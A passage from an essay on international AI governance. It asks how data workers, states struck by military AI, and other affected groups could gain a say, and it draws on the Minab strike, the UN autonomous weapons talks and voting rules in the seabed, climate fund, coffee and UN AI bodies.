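Terry Macdonald, a political theorist writing in the same book as Gould, focuses more on where having a say would help people. Many kinds of institution govern the world, including states, companies, international bodies and advocacy groups, so Macdonald would give affected people power inside many existing institutions instead of relying on one world vote. In Macdonald's view, a seat in an institution that affects people is useful to them only if the institution can advance their interests and enough of its other participants share those interests. Macdonald argues that companies often consult local communities without changing much because companies aren't equipped to serve most of the communities' interests.

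This fits the Kenyan case well. A place on a staff committee at Sama would have given moderators little power over Meta, but the courts made Meta answer them. Macdonald suggests that states could open their courts to foreigners with a grievance, which is roughly how the Ethiopians came to sue in Nairobi. If data workers have the most power in court, the new limit on suing foreign companies could hurt them more than the loss of a vote at an international conference.

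Macdonald accepts that building on existing institutions can leave injustices in place and even strengthen them. The Ethiopians could sue in Nairobi only because Facebook had its posts reviewed there. People in a country with no content review office, or with courts that obey the president, would have much less to build on.

### Why states might still be the best representatives

Even Kenya offers some support for Thomas Christiano's view that states are the best existing means of holding power to account. The judges who ruled against Meta are part of the Kenyan state, as the president is. The workers challenging the bill rely on the constitution, which they say Parliament broke by failing to consult the public. Unlike the Oversight Lab, Ruto is elected, and Kenyans can vote him out. A government also has to consider people who want data jobs, while a union of former moderators might not.

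But elections are a weak protection for such a small group. Kenya had about 22 million registered voters in 2022, so the 1,108 people Sama planned to lay off amount to about one voter in 20,000. Moderators who came to Nairobi from other countries cannot vote there. Voters also need to know what their government has agreed to. *Inside Kenya's Hidden Deals with Big Tech* (Atieno, Chukunzira and Saba, 2026), the English version of The Continent's investigation, counted at least 12 dealings between the Kenyan state and technology companies since 2023, and much of what lay behind them was hidden from the public.

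Kenya's courts can overrule its government at home, but in an international body the president's diplomats would normally speak and vote for the country, even if the courts or the workers strongly disagreed with them.

### Citizens' panels and workers' seats

Panels of ordinary citizens are one way to hear from people other than diplomats. Davies's *A Citizens Track on AI Governance* summarises a 2026 proposal to connect public assemblies around the world to the UN's talks on AI and to the 2027 AI summit in Geneva. The organisers of these meetings would create "docking points", where they would have to consider the assemblies' conclusions. Citizens would have no vote, though, so governments could still ignore them.

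A panel chosen by lottery could judge fairly between data workers and people who want their jobs, because most of its members would belong to neither group. But it might contain no data workers. If 100,000 of Kenya's roughly 30 million adults did data work, a random panel of 100 would have about a 70 per cent chance of including none. Organisers would have to reserve places for data workers or call them as witnesses.

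Data workers could instead have seats of their own. At the International Labour Organization's annual conference, each country has two delegates for its government, one for employers and one for workers, and each delegate votes separately. Kenya's worker delegate can therefore vote against Kenya's government and side with worker delegates from other countries. Worker delegates have a quarter of the votes, so even if they all agree, they need the support of a third of the other delegates to reach half. Gould wants labour to have a larger share of the votes and the organisation to have real power to enforce its standards.

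A national union federation might pay little attention to a few thousand data workers, so a body for frontier AI would need to let those workers choose their own delegates. Kenya already has organisations that could nominate candidates. A representative of the content moderators and the president of the Data Labelers Association together opposed a bill that would shield tech companies from lawsuits in August 2025, according to Nation's *Kenyan draft law sparks outrage for shielding tech companies from lawsuits*. An election would need a list of eligible workers, which the contractors have and may not want to share. The workers would also need protection from dismissal and from non-disclosure agreements that stop them describing their jobs.

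If data workers get votes of their own, their government should not get votes for the same stakes. In the liability agreement example, the Kenyan government would keep 40,000 votes and the Kenyan data workers would have 30,000. The Kenyan votes would still go against the agreement by 10,000, the same margin as if everyone affected had voted in person, but data workers in other countries could add their votes to those of the Kenyan workers.

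## Military AI: states that build it and states where it is used

In a war, many of the people most at risk from AI live in the country under attack, and no army wants to give its enemy a say over its weapons. The states that build military AI therefore have interests directly opposed to those of the states that suffer from it, although some states do both.

### The strike on the school in Minab

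The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. That day, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school and its grounds in Minab, a town in southern Iran. A UN mission reported 157 deaths and saw grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, according to *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026). *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), which summarizes a Bloomberg investigation, reports that at least 123 of the dead were children.

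American forces used Maven, a system from the American company Palantir, to help choose targets. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reported that Maven helped them strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Bloomberg reported that the school was among the sites Maven recommended. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time, so a frontier model may have played some part. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike.

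Officials involved in an internal Pentagon review told Bloomberg that flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI were to blame. Some headlines went further, including *Les enquêteurs du Pentagone affirment que l'IA de Palantir est à l'origine*, which puts Palantir's AI at the origin of the strike. The article's text, like Erfan's, lists AI as one cause among several. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026).

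The Pentagon had still not published its findings by late November. According to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026), the American military had not officially acknowledged responsibility in September, though it had tightened its targeting procedures and was using more AI to check intelligence. The retired general David Petraeus believes that a person made the final decision. Even if he is right, it is unclear whether that person had the time or information to notice the mistake.

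How much AI contributed to the deaths in Minab affects how much say Iran should have over a rule on AI targeting. The rule would have saved everyone who died there if analysts working without Maven would have noticed that the target was a school. It would have made no difference if they would have picked the same target from the same old images. Iran's stake in the rule, as opposed to its stake in the danger, therefore depends partly on the findings of an investigation that the United States controls.

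### Builders, users and places struck

In Minab, an American company built the system, the American military used it and the people who died were in Iran. The war in Gaza had a similar pattern. For *'Lavender'*, an investigation in the Israeli magazine +972, Abraham (2024) interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers about a system that had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. Officers often spent about 20 seconds on a name before approving a bombing, although they knew the system was wrong about one time in ten. The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants and said its systems only help analysts cross-check information.

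The builder and the user can also be different states. A UN panel of experts reported in 2021 that forces allied with Libya's government had used the Kargu-2, a Turkish-built drone that can attack without a link to an operator, against other Libyans.

Ukraine builds, uses and suffers from military AI. Some of its drones can stay on a target after losing radio contact, and Russian drones attack its cities. Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, reported that a Ukrainian drone developer said the Minab school strike had exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare. Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect?*, observes that many governments have quietly tolerated Ukraine's autonomous weapons because they sympathise with its cause. Iran, where the Minab strike took place, also builds attack drones that Russia has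 used against Ukraine. If states that build military AI and states where it is used in strikes voted in separate blocs, Ukraine and Iran could each claim a place in either.

### The talks in Geneva

The UN's talks on autonomous weapons cover only military AI that selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. If a person approved Maven's recommendation in Minab, a complete ban on autonomous weapons would probably not have prevented the strike.

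A UN special rapporteur called for a moratorium on these weapons in 2013, and governments soon began discussing them under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. Human Rights Watch (2024) reported that in November 2023 the parties agreed to meet for up to 20 days over two years to work out the elements of an agreement "without prejudging its nature", which left open whether it would be binding. By September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft from these talks. A year later, nearly 130 countries agreed on a text defining the weapons, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026).

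The parties then had to decide at a conference in November 2026 whether to start negotiating a treaty. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted to finish a binding treaty within a year. More than 100 states had been pushing for new law, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report. An all-night session failed to overcome Russia's objections. The Jerusalem Post's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* names Israel and the United States as opponents too. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026).

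On 21 November the conference settled for a mandate to "elaborate" an agreement by 2028 (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). The agreement may contain no legal obligations. AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) presents this outcome as a way forward, while Deen's *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (2026) presents it as a dead end. States have at least agreed, for the first time in 13 years of talks, to start developing rules, but they will again need consensus to finish them.

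### Who gains from a veto when there is no rule

Consensus gives the 128 parties an equal voice, because any of them can block a decision. Panama has the same formal power as Russia, but it wants a treaty, and a veto can only prevent one. Russia wants to remain unrestricted, as it is now, and can do so by blocking a treaty.

A large group is also likely to include someone who objects. If each of the 128 parties had a 99 per cent chance of accepting a text, independently of the others, the chance that all would accept it would be 0.99¹²⁸, or about 28 per cent. Under consensus, an objector can block a text however small its stake. For example, if a treaty would benefit each of 127 states by 10 points and harm the last by 1 point, Brighouse and Fleurbaey's weighted majority would adopt it by 1,270 votes to 1, but the last state could block it under consensus.

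Vetoes also protect existing rules, such as the convention's 1995 ban on blinding laser weapons, though a party can escape a rule by leaving the convention with a year's notice.

Defenders of consensus can reply that a treaty without Russia and the United States would not restrain the armies that matter most. Like Scher and colleagues' case for a council of two, this argument bases a state's say on its leverage rather than on how much AI could harm it.

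### The votes in the General Assembly

The Arms Control Association explained that supporters of a treaty have also gone to the UN General Assembly, where a majority decides. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, wants a forum "accessible to all and blockable by none" (*161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly*, 2024).

In December 2024 the UN General Assembly voted 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions, to hold two days of informal talks on autonomous weapons in New York (Klare, *UN Moves to Expand Autonomous Weapons Discussions*, 2024). In 2025 it voted 164 to 6, with 7 abstentions, to ask the Geneva group to complete its work "with a view to future negotiations" (United Nations, *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*, 2025). The Assembly's disarmament committee had passed the same resolutions a few weeks earlier,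 by 161 to 3 in 2024 and 156 to 5 in 2025 (for the 2025 vote, Stop Killer Robots, *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, 2025). Support held up in 2026, when 163 states backed a resolution (Stop Killer Robots, *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*).

The number in favour stayed about the same, but some military powers became more hostile. Only Russia, Belarus and North Korea opposed the 2024 resolution. The United States voted for it and Israel abstained, but a year later both voted against, as did Burundi. China and Iran abstained in both years. Human Rights Watch reported that Ukraine also abstained in 2024, but it was not among those opposing or abstaining in 2025. Iran and Ukraine both face attack from states with advanced weapons, but neither consistently supported rules, perhaps partly because both use drones themselves.

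Iran's abstention also shows that a government's vote can be a poor guide to the danger its people face. In 2025 the Assembly voted 167 to 5 for a separate resolution on military AI in general, including systems such as Maven. Iran abstained on that one too, a few months before the strike on Minab. The State of Palestine was a sponsor of the autonomous weapons resolutions in 2024 and 2025 but could not vote on either because it is a UN observer, not a full member. People in Gaza therefore had no vote of their own, even under a rule that gives every member one vote.

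The 2025 resolution would still have passed easily if votes had been weighted by population. The six states that opposed it have about 540 million people between them, less than 7 per cent of the world's population. The abstaining states have about 1.7 billion, mostly because of China.

Winning these votes gives the majority limited influence because General Assembly resolutions do not bind states to change their weapons. Stop Killer Robots also complained that a few heavily armed states had secured a much weaker text in 2024, even though they could not have blocked it. The majority could negotiate a treaty without the military powers, as it did with the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. That treaty had 74 parties by October 2025, but none was a nuclear-armed state.

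### The doctrine of specially affected states

A state that refuses to sign a treaty may still have to follow the same rule if it becomes customary law. A rule becomes customary when states generally follow it because they believe the law requires it. In *North Sea Continental Shelf* (1969), the International Court of Justice explained how a treaty rule could become custom, and gave particular weight to the practice of states whose interests were specially affected.

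The case concerned how West Germany, Denmark and the Netherlands should divide the North Sea seabed. A 1958 convention set the boundary at equal distance from the states' coasts, unless they agreed otherwise or special circumstances justified another line. West Germany had not ratified the convention, and the equal-distance rule would have given it a small share because its coast curves inwards. Denmark and the Netherlands argued that the rule had become customary law and so bound West Germany anyway.

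The Court disagreed, holding that a treaty rule could become custom even in a short time, but only if state practice was extensive and virtually uniform, "including that of States whose interests are specially affected". A state is therefore specially affected when a matter affects its interests more than those of other states. Here, a coastal state would count for more than a landlocked one, which had no shelf to divide. The UN Charter uses a similar phrase for states that may join Security Council discussions but not vote.

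The judges did not define the phrase further. The doctrine gives specially affected states something closer to a group veto than a set number of votes, since a customary rule can hardly form if most of them reject it. Governments therefore have good reason to argue about which states belong to the group.

### Owners and potential victims of nuclear weapons

The main dispute has been about nuclear arms. In the 1990s the General Assembly asked the Court whether using them was ever lawful. The United States argued that customary law could not prohibit their use over the objections of the nuclear-armed states, which it considered the most specially affected. A prohibition would have taken away weapons those states had built their defence on.

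Judge Mohamed Shahabuddeen rejected this in his dissent from the Court's 1996 opinion. For a weapon that could destroy humanity, he wrote, the test should be the consequences of using it, not who owns it. All states would then be equally affected, because all have an equal right to exist. The Court found no comprehensive ban in customary law, partly because many states still relied on nuclear deterrence. It did not decide which states were specially affected.

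Shahabuddeen's view supports giving every state an equal say over a danger that threatens everyone. Weighting states by their people's stakes would instead give India far more say than Tuvalu, as it does for loss of control of AI.

The nuclear argument returned to the General Assembly in 2025, when 118 states voted for a resolution demanding human control over nuclear command systems that include AI. Nine voted against, including six nuclear-armed states: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea. Those six votes would count heavily against such a rule becoming customary law if owning nuclear weapons makes a state specially affected, but the 118 have at least as good a claim to that status if it depends on exposure to nuclear war.

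In *Specially-Affected States and the Formation of Custom* (2018), the international law scholar Kevin Jon Heller describes how the United States has used the doctrine of specially affected states to claim a privileged role for itself and other powerful states. In 2007, for instance, two senior American government lawyers criticised a Red Cross study of the customary laws of war for treating the practice of states with little experience of war as equal to that of states with much more.

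Heller argues that the American approach is fundamentally flawed because a practice can affect the states that suffer it as much as those that carry it out, and military power does not by itself make a state specially affected. He concludes that the doctrine, read coherently, would give the global South more power over customary international law than the United States and other rich countries would ever accept.

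The Red Cross study had come close to the American position on one point. It counted states developing blinding lasers as specially affected by a rule on those weapons, even though other states might be the victims. It also noted that every state can suffer from weapons that others use. The two claims are compatible, but the study did not settle how much weight to give owners and potential victims.

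### Which reading fits proportional voice

The states specially affected by rules on military AI would include the United States, China, Russia and Israel if the criterion is building the weapons. If it is being struck by them, the group would include Iran, Lebanon, Palestine and the African countries with civil wars where Deen reports that armies are deploying autonomous weapons. Ukraine would belong to both groups.

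To compare the two readings with proportional voice, suppose a rule required analysts to check each target that AI recommends against recent images. It would save 500 civilians in the country under attack, but it would also slow the attacking army, and 50 more of its soldiers would die. Counting each life equally, and leaving other effects aside, the three approaches would divide the votes between the two countries as follows:

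| | Attacking state | State under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Only builders count | 100% | 0% |
| Only places struck count | 0% | 100% |
| Votes follow lives at stake | 9% | 91% |

In this example, basing a state's say on whether military AI is used to strike it comes much closer to proportional voice than basing it on whether the state builds the weapons. Owning a weapon is not a stake, and neither is knowing a lot about AI. But builders should still have some say, because a rule can make their people less safe.

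A state that often comes under attack has a strong claim to votes on military AI rules, but it may not vote for restrictions. Suppose a ban on autonomous drones would save 50 Ukrainians from Russian weapons, but 500 others would die because Ukraine could no longer hold off a larger army. Ukraine should then have a large say and use it to oppose the ban.

The hardest cases arise when a military power says its weapons prevent a war. If American military AI deterred a war that would kill a million people, Americans and many others would have a huge stake in keeping that AI. The evidence for such claims is often secret, so outsiders could rarely tell whether a government was exaggerating to gain more votes on AI rules.

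Brighouse and Fleurbaey's basic calculation also counts the lives of attacking soldiers, even if their government started the war unlawfully, so an invader gets votes because its own invasion put its soldiers in danger. Measuring stakes against what people are morally entitled to would avoid this, because nobody is entitled to an easier invasion. But states would first have to agree on who the aggressor was, and in most wars each side blames the other.

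Even Heller's reading would give states under attack only limited power. They could help stop a customary rule from forming, but many of them want a new prohibition, which they can't create without wide support from other states. The power would be more useful when an army claims that custom now lets it do something the law used to forbid. For example, the laws of war already require attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. If armies began to claim that spending a few seconds approving an AI recommendation met this requirement, protests from the states under attack would weigh heavily against that claim becoming law.

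## International bodies that reserve votes or seats for affected states

Governments usually argue about which states a rule specially affects only after a dispute has begun. Some treaties settle this in advance by reserving seats or votes for states with a particular interest. Governments have done so for seabed mining, climate damage, the coffee trade and, in a weaker form, the use of force. The drafters of these arrangements had to decide how to measure each state's stake and who should check the figures, and drafters of AI rules would face the same problems.

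### Chambered voting on seabed mining

The International Seabed Authority controls mining on the ocean floor beyond any country's jurisdiction, where there are large deposits of nickel, copper, cobalt and manganese. Every member has one vote in its Assembly, but a Council of 36 decides whether a company may mine. The Centre for International Law's *1994 Agreement Relating to the Implementation of Part XI* (1994), an unofficial copy of the treaty that set up the present Council, lists five groups of members:

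| Group | Seats | Who qualifies | Chamber |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumers | 4 | States with over 2% of world consumption or net imports of the minerals | Own chamber |
| Investors | 4 | Chosen from the eight states that have invested most in seabed mining | Own chamber |
| Exporters | 4 | Major net exporters of the same minerals from their own territory | Own chamber |
| Special interests | 6 | Developing states, such as islands, landlocked states and those with large populations | Joint chamber of developing states |
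| Regions | 18 | States chosen to balance the world's regions | Developing states join the chamber above; others have none |

Chambered voting groups members into chambers by interest and lets a majority of any one chamber block a decision. The Council must first try to reach consensus. If that fails, a substantive decision needs two thirds of the votes and must not have a majority against it in any chamber. Three consumers, three investors or three exporters can therefore stop a decision that the other 33 members want. The mining regulations still need consensus, so any member can block them.

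A chamber protects a small group with a lot to lose. However, like consensus, it also lets a group with little to lose block a decision that would do more good than harm.

### Why countries that mine on land have a chamber

Seabed mining would add to the world's supply of minerals and push prices down. The Democratic Republic of Congo, which mines most of the world's cobalt, could lose export income even if nobody mined near its territory. At least two of the four mineral exporters on the International Seabed Authority's Council must be developing states whose economies depend substantially on those exports.

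The exporters would lose business to a cheaper competitor, which by Mill's reasoning gives them no claim to protection, but governments gave them a veto anyway. This is a useful precedent for the Philippines, whose call centres AI may undercut in much the same way. An important difference is that Filipinos have no share in American AI models, while the Congolese have a share in the seabed minerals that might undercut them, because the treaty calls those minerals "the common heritage of mankind".

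The 1994 agreement also removed a protection for exporters by cancelling the limit that the 1982 convention would have placed on how much companies could mine from the seabed. Developing exporters can instead receive aid if seabed mining seriously harms their economies. The money comes from mining companies' payments and voluntary contributions. The Authority pays its own running costs first, so the aid fund could be nearly empty when an exporter first needs it.

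Before each election, the Assembly lists the states that qualify for each group. It identifies consumers using the latest five years of statistics. Council members serve for four years, so a country whose mineral exports collapse can stop qualifying for an exporter's seat. A state that qualifies for more than one group may represent only one of them.

The consumers' group has one fixed seat, reserved for the country that had the world's largest economy when the convention came into force in November 1994. That country was the United States, which has never ratified the convention. The seat would not pass to China if China's economy became larger.

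### One mining application under two rules

Suppose a company applies to mine nickel from the international seabed. A commission of experts reviews the application before the 36-member Council of the International Seabed Authority votes on it. If the commission recommends refusal or makes no recommendation, the Council follows its ordinary rule, under which a majority of the four members in seats reserved for mineral exporters can block approval. Three exporters could therefore stop the mine even if the other 33 members voted for it.

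If the commission recommends approval, the Council must approve the mine unless two thirds of its members, including a majority in every chamber, vote to refuse. If 34 members vote to refuse and two investors vote to approve, the company still gets its contract, because the investors' chamber is split two against two and has no majority for refusal. The company also gets the contract if the Council does not decide within a set period, normally 60 days.

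The exporters' veto is therefore strong only when the experts have not backed a mine. Once they have, the chambers mainly protect investors. If a world body licensed AI training runs in this way, two developer states could prevent 34 others from blocking a run.

Many of the Authority's decisions need one body to propose and another to decide (Wolfrum 1995), and the 1994 agreement extended this practice. On matters within the Council's powers, the Assembly can accept the Council's recommendation or send it back, but it can't substitute its own.

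It is hard to tell whether the exporters' seats have changed any decision. The exporters' chamber does not seem to have decided any recorded vote, but the Council looks for consensus and may drop a proposal as soon as three exporters object.

### Seats on the climate loss and damage fund

At the 2023 climate conference in Dubai, governments adopted the rules of a fund to help developing countries deal with harm from climate change. The fund's board has 12 members from developed countries and 14 from developing ones, according to Devex's *New climate fund makes progress on a leader but not on scale*. The governing instrument, which Gender Climate Tracker reproduces, reserves two of the 14 seats for small island developing states and two for the least developed countries. Africa, Asia-Pacific, and Latin America and the Caribbean have three each, and the last seat goes to a developing country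 outside these groups.

The board also tries to reach consensus first. If it can't, a decision needs four fifths of the votes. When all 26 members vote, a proposal needs 21 votes to pass, so six members can block it. The four members for island states and least developed countries would need two allies to block a proposal. The 14 members from developing countries, voting together, would need seven members from developed countries to pass one.

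The UN reviews its list of least developed countries every three years, using figures for income, health, education and vulnerability to shocks. It has no agreed criteria for small island states, and its list of them includes Singapore, a rich country. Neither list measures climate damage. Pakistan is on neither, although floods killed more than 1,700 people there in 2022.

The board has reserved money as well as seats for small island states and least developed countries. They will get half of the $250 million available in the fund's first phase, according to e-mc2.gr's *Loss and damage fund to hand out $250 million in initial phase*, which calls this one of the most hotly debated issues. With grants of $5 million to $20 million, their half would pay for between 6 and 25 projects. They have 15 per cent of the reserved seats and votes, so the guaranteed money may be worth more to them than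 the seats.

The seats may have helped these states win their half. But other members had to agree to it, and some donors may have wanted to concentrate the money on poor countries anyway. Developing countries had already won a smaller argument in 2024, when the board put the words "loss and damage" in the fund's name. A campaigner told Devex that mainly the United States had objected to them.

Reserved seats have not made it easier for the board to agree on how to compare needs. The board failed to adopt a proposed method for assessing funding requests, according to SLYCAN Trust's *Key Outcomes of the 8th meeting of the Board of the Fund*. It planned to consider the first requests under more general criteria, such as regional balance.

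The board can decide who receives grants and on what terms, but it can't make rich countries pay into the fund or cut their emissions. It is also accountable to all the parties to the UN climate convention and the Paris Agreement (Climate Funds Update, 2026). A similar fund for AI might pay to retrain call centre workers in Manila. A seat on its board would give the Philippines a say over how that money is spent, but not over the limit on AI training that determined how many workers needed retraining.

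### Votes by trade in the coffee agreements

The International Coffee Agreement of 1962 supported the price of coffee by limiting how much each exporting country could sell. Exporters and importers voted as separate groups, each group had 1,000 votes, and most of the important decisions needed two thirds of the votes in both. Bilder, who took part in the talks as a lawyer for the United States, described in *The International Coffee Agreement* how governments arrived at this arrangement.

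Giving coffee importers and exporters half the votes each matches the money at stake, because a price rise costs importers about as much as exporters gain, but it ignores how much more the price affects people's lives in exporting countries. A coffee drinker in Ohio would hardly notice a slightly higher price, while coffee brought in 51 per cent of Brazil's export earnings and 59 per cent of El Salvador's in 1961.

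Within each group, votes mostly followed trade. Brazil had almost 40 per cent of exports and the United States almost 52 per cent of imports, so smaller countries feared that their votes would be worthless. The negotiators agreed that no country could have more than 40 per cent of its group's votes. Brazil and the United States rejected a lower limit of 30 per cent. The negotiators also agreed that each group would share out up to 150 votes equally, and they found a formula that prevented any single country from defeating a proposal.

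Trade volume measures a country's total stake in coffee, not how much the country depends on it. El Salvador depended on coffee more than Brazil did, but it grew at most 5 per cent of the world's coffee, while Brazil grew about half. Smaller countries wanted dependence to count when the conference set export quotas. The quotas mainly followed past production, although the largest producers accepted the biggest percentage cuts.

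The International Coffee Organization, which runs the agreements, still divides votes by trade. According to the International Coffee Organization's *Distribution of votes for the calculation of contributions for coffee year 2025/26* (2025), each member has five basic votes. The rest depend on its average exports or imports over the previous four calendar years. The 42 exporting members use up 210 of their side's 1,000 votes as basic votes, which leaves 790 to divide by trade. Brazil has 40.5 per cent of these members' exports, so

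Brazil's votes = 5 + 0.405 × 790 = 325

India has 55 votes. The Philippines, which exports almost no coffee, has only the basic five. The organisation recalculates the votes every year, so a country that loses trade soon loses the votes that came with it. The Council, which includes all members, approves the new totals.

Trade is much easier to measure than most stakes in AI, but governments still argued over the coffee figures in 1962. The conference based quotas on production estimates from the US Department of Agriculture, which Ethiopia and Congo attacked as far too low. Bilder also recalls that countries pressed for larger quotas until the total exceeded the expected demand for coffee, so the negotiators had to limit first-year exports to 99 per cent of the agreed quotas.

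Votes also determine how much members pay towards the organisation's budget, so exaggerating their trade would cost them money. But poor countries can lose their votes if they don't pay. In October 2025, 14 exporting members, including Malawi, Tanzania and Yemen, had no votes because they were persistently behind with their payments. Redistributing their votes raised Brazil's total from 325 to 358.

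The ceilings on votes do not always prevent a veto. The European Union's 82 per cent of the importing members' trade would give it about 795 votes, but no member may have two thirds of its side's votes, so the EU has 666. The Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *International Coffee Agreement 2022* (2024), the text of a newer agreement, requires 70 per cent of the votes on each side when consensus fails. Under that rule, the EU could block any decision alone. Brazil could too with its 325 votes, since the other exporters together would have only 67 per cent. The newer agreement would change the numbers somewhat, because it bases votes on the value of trade as well as its volume.

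The International Coffee Agreement is the clearest case of votes deciding outcomes. Members voted on export quotas in 1982, passing some proposals and rejecting others. *A Note on the International Coffee Agreement* (Bates and Lien, 1984) treats these votes as a game in which countries form winning coalitions, and tests whether the game's solution can distinguish the proposals that passed from those that failed. Quotas determined how much coffee a country could sell, so a vote could directly affect its income. Importers could also stop exporters from setting quotas alone.

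### Affected states in the Security Council

Under Article 31 of the UN Charter, a UN member that is not on the Security Council may join the discussion of a question, "without vote", if the Council considers that member's interests specially affected. After the strike on Minab, for example, the Council could invite Iran to speak, but Iran could not vote on any resolution and the United States could veto one. Article 31 only lets an affected state be heard, while the doctrine of specially affected states in customary law can give its objections legal weight.

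Article 44 gives more power over a much narrower subject. When the Council has decided to use force and wants troops that a country outside the Council has promised under a special agreement with the UN, it must offer that country a part in the decisions about how to use those troops. The country gets no say in whether to use force.

Neither article contains a numerical measure of a state's stake. Under Article 31, the Council judges case by case whether a question specially affects a state. Under Article 44, the Council has no discretion to exclude a country that it asks for troops.

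Article 44 has never changed a decision, because no country has concluded one of the agreements it depends on. States that are not on the Council often speak there, but it is hard to show that a speech changed a vote.

Article 44 of the UN Charter gives a country a vote because its own soldiers would carry out the decision. A similar rule for AI would give a country a vote on how an international body used inspectors or computers the country had lent. A country that had lent nothing would get no vote, even if the AI rules affected its people.

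### The right to leave

Bilder quotes the lawyer Stanley Metzger's 1954 explanation of why small countries accept weighted votes. Metzger thought they did so because the commitments were measurable in money or goods, the treaty left large countries little room to impose new obligations, and a dissatisfied member could leave quickly. Large countries knew this, so they had a reason not to push their advantage too far.

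Later research supports the connection between weighted votes and a right to leave. *How legal safeguards stabilise power relations in international organisations*, by Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans, compares the founding treaties of international organisations. It reports exit clauses in 41 per cent of those that decide unanimously (39 of 94), 57 per cent of those that decide by majority with one vote per state (70 of 122), and 77 per cent of those with weighted votes (37 of 48). The counts are from *Insuring the weak*, an earlier draft of the study.

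Their explanation is that a state with a veto can block policies that would harm it, while a state that others can outvote needs other protection. Suppose a small country would gain 10 points by joining an organisation, but the larger members could later adopt a policy that would make it lose 15. If it expected this and had neither a veto nor a right to leave, it would not join. With an exit clause, it would leave if the loss exceeded 10, so larger members who wanted it to stay would have to moderate the policy.

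The pattern remained when the researchers allowed for other differences, such as the organisation's subject and how unequal its founders were in power. An exit clause was about 40 per cent likely under unanimity and almost 70 per cent otherwise. They do not claim that the voting rule causes the exit clause, since founders choose both together. In one of their examples, the Seabed Authority, developing countries feared that weighted votes would favour rich countries, and the founders settled on majority voting with a right to leave.

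A threat to leave works only if the other members would lose something. A coffee exporter that left a quota agreement could sell as much as it liked and weaken the quotas for everyone else. A ban on AI training would hardly depend on whether the Philippines stayed in. An exit clause, like the right to refuse an agreement, would therefore help the United States and China most, although they need protection least.

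Daßler and his co-authors report that major powers increasingly use exit clauses and vetoes to pressure international organisations, although both were meant to reassure weaker members. They suggest special penalties for powerful members that leave. The United States left the International Coffee Organization in 2018.

The organisation carried on. In a study of 532 international organisations, von Borzyskowski found that withdrawals generally do not end them, though losing a founding member can hasten the end. The departure of an economically powerful state even seemed to help organisations survive, often because they reformed or the state came back. But a body that regulates AI could survive an American withdrawal with its council, budget and inspectors and still be useless, because American companies could train whatever models they liked.

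## One vote per state: the UN's AI forums and the whaling commission

The General Assembly created the UN's two AI forums, and each of its 193 members has one vote in each, regardless of its exports, its imports or how AI might affect its people. The forums are too new to show much about how equal votes work when stakes differ widely. The International Whaling Commission has given each member one vote since the 1940s, and its record is less reassuring.

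### The vote on the scientific panel

On 26 August 2025, the General Assembly set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance by consensus, according to Digital Policy Alert's *UN General Assembly adopted resolution on establishment of Independent International Scientific Panel*. The panel's 40 experts write a yearly report that draws together existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects, but they can't make rules.

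Two UN agencies and the UN's digital office reviewed more than 2,600 candidates (Particle.news' *UN General Assembly Appoints 40-Member Scientific Panel on AI After Recorded Vote*). Secretary-General António Guterres recommended 40, and in February 2026 the Assembly voted on the whole list at once. The experts serve for three years in a personal capacity, not as delegates of their governments.

The list passed by 117 votes to 2. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* records that the United States asked for the vote and called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". Only the United States and Paraguay voted no. American allies in Europe and Asia voted yes, as did Russia and China, the Inquirer reported. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to the Russian nominee, who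 it said managed a large state-owned bank. The Assembly voted on the list as a whole, so Ukraine could not vote against one nominee without voting against the other 39.

The other 72 members did not vote. A state also loses its vote in the Assembly if it falls two full years behind on its contributions, so equal votes at the UN depend on payment, as do the trade-based votes in the coffee organisation.

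The United States is home to several of the leading AI companies, but it had no more power than Paraguay to stop the panel. It could have blocked a text in the Geneva weapons talks, which work by consensus. But losing the vote did it little harm, because the panel summarises research and places no duties on American developers.

### What the panel has reported

The experts finished their first assessment in three months (Xinhua, *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system*, 2026) and released it just before the Dialogue opened in July. They warned that safeguards were not keeping up with AI's abilities. According to UNRIC's *From AI to ‘killer robots’*, they also warned that AI could cause a catastrophe, either through human misuse or on its own.

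The panel gives an official in Manila a source of evidence that no AI company controls. *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* (Finlay, 2026) contrasts the panel with the G7 summit a few weeks earlier, where heads of state met technology executives while the rest of the world watched. Finlay helped lead a session at the Dialogue, so this is a participant's view. Every state could vote on the panel, but its 40 seats leave at least 150 countries without an expert of their own.

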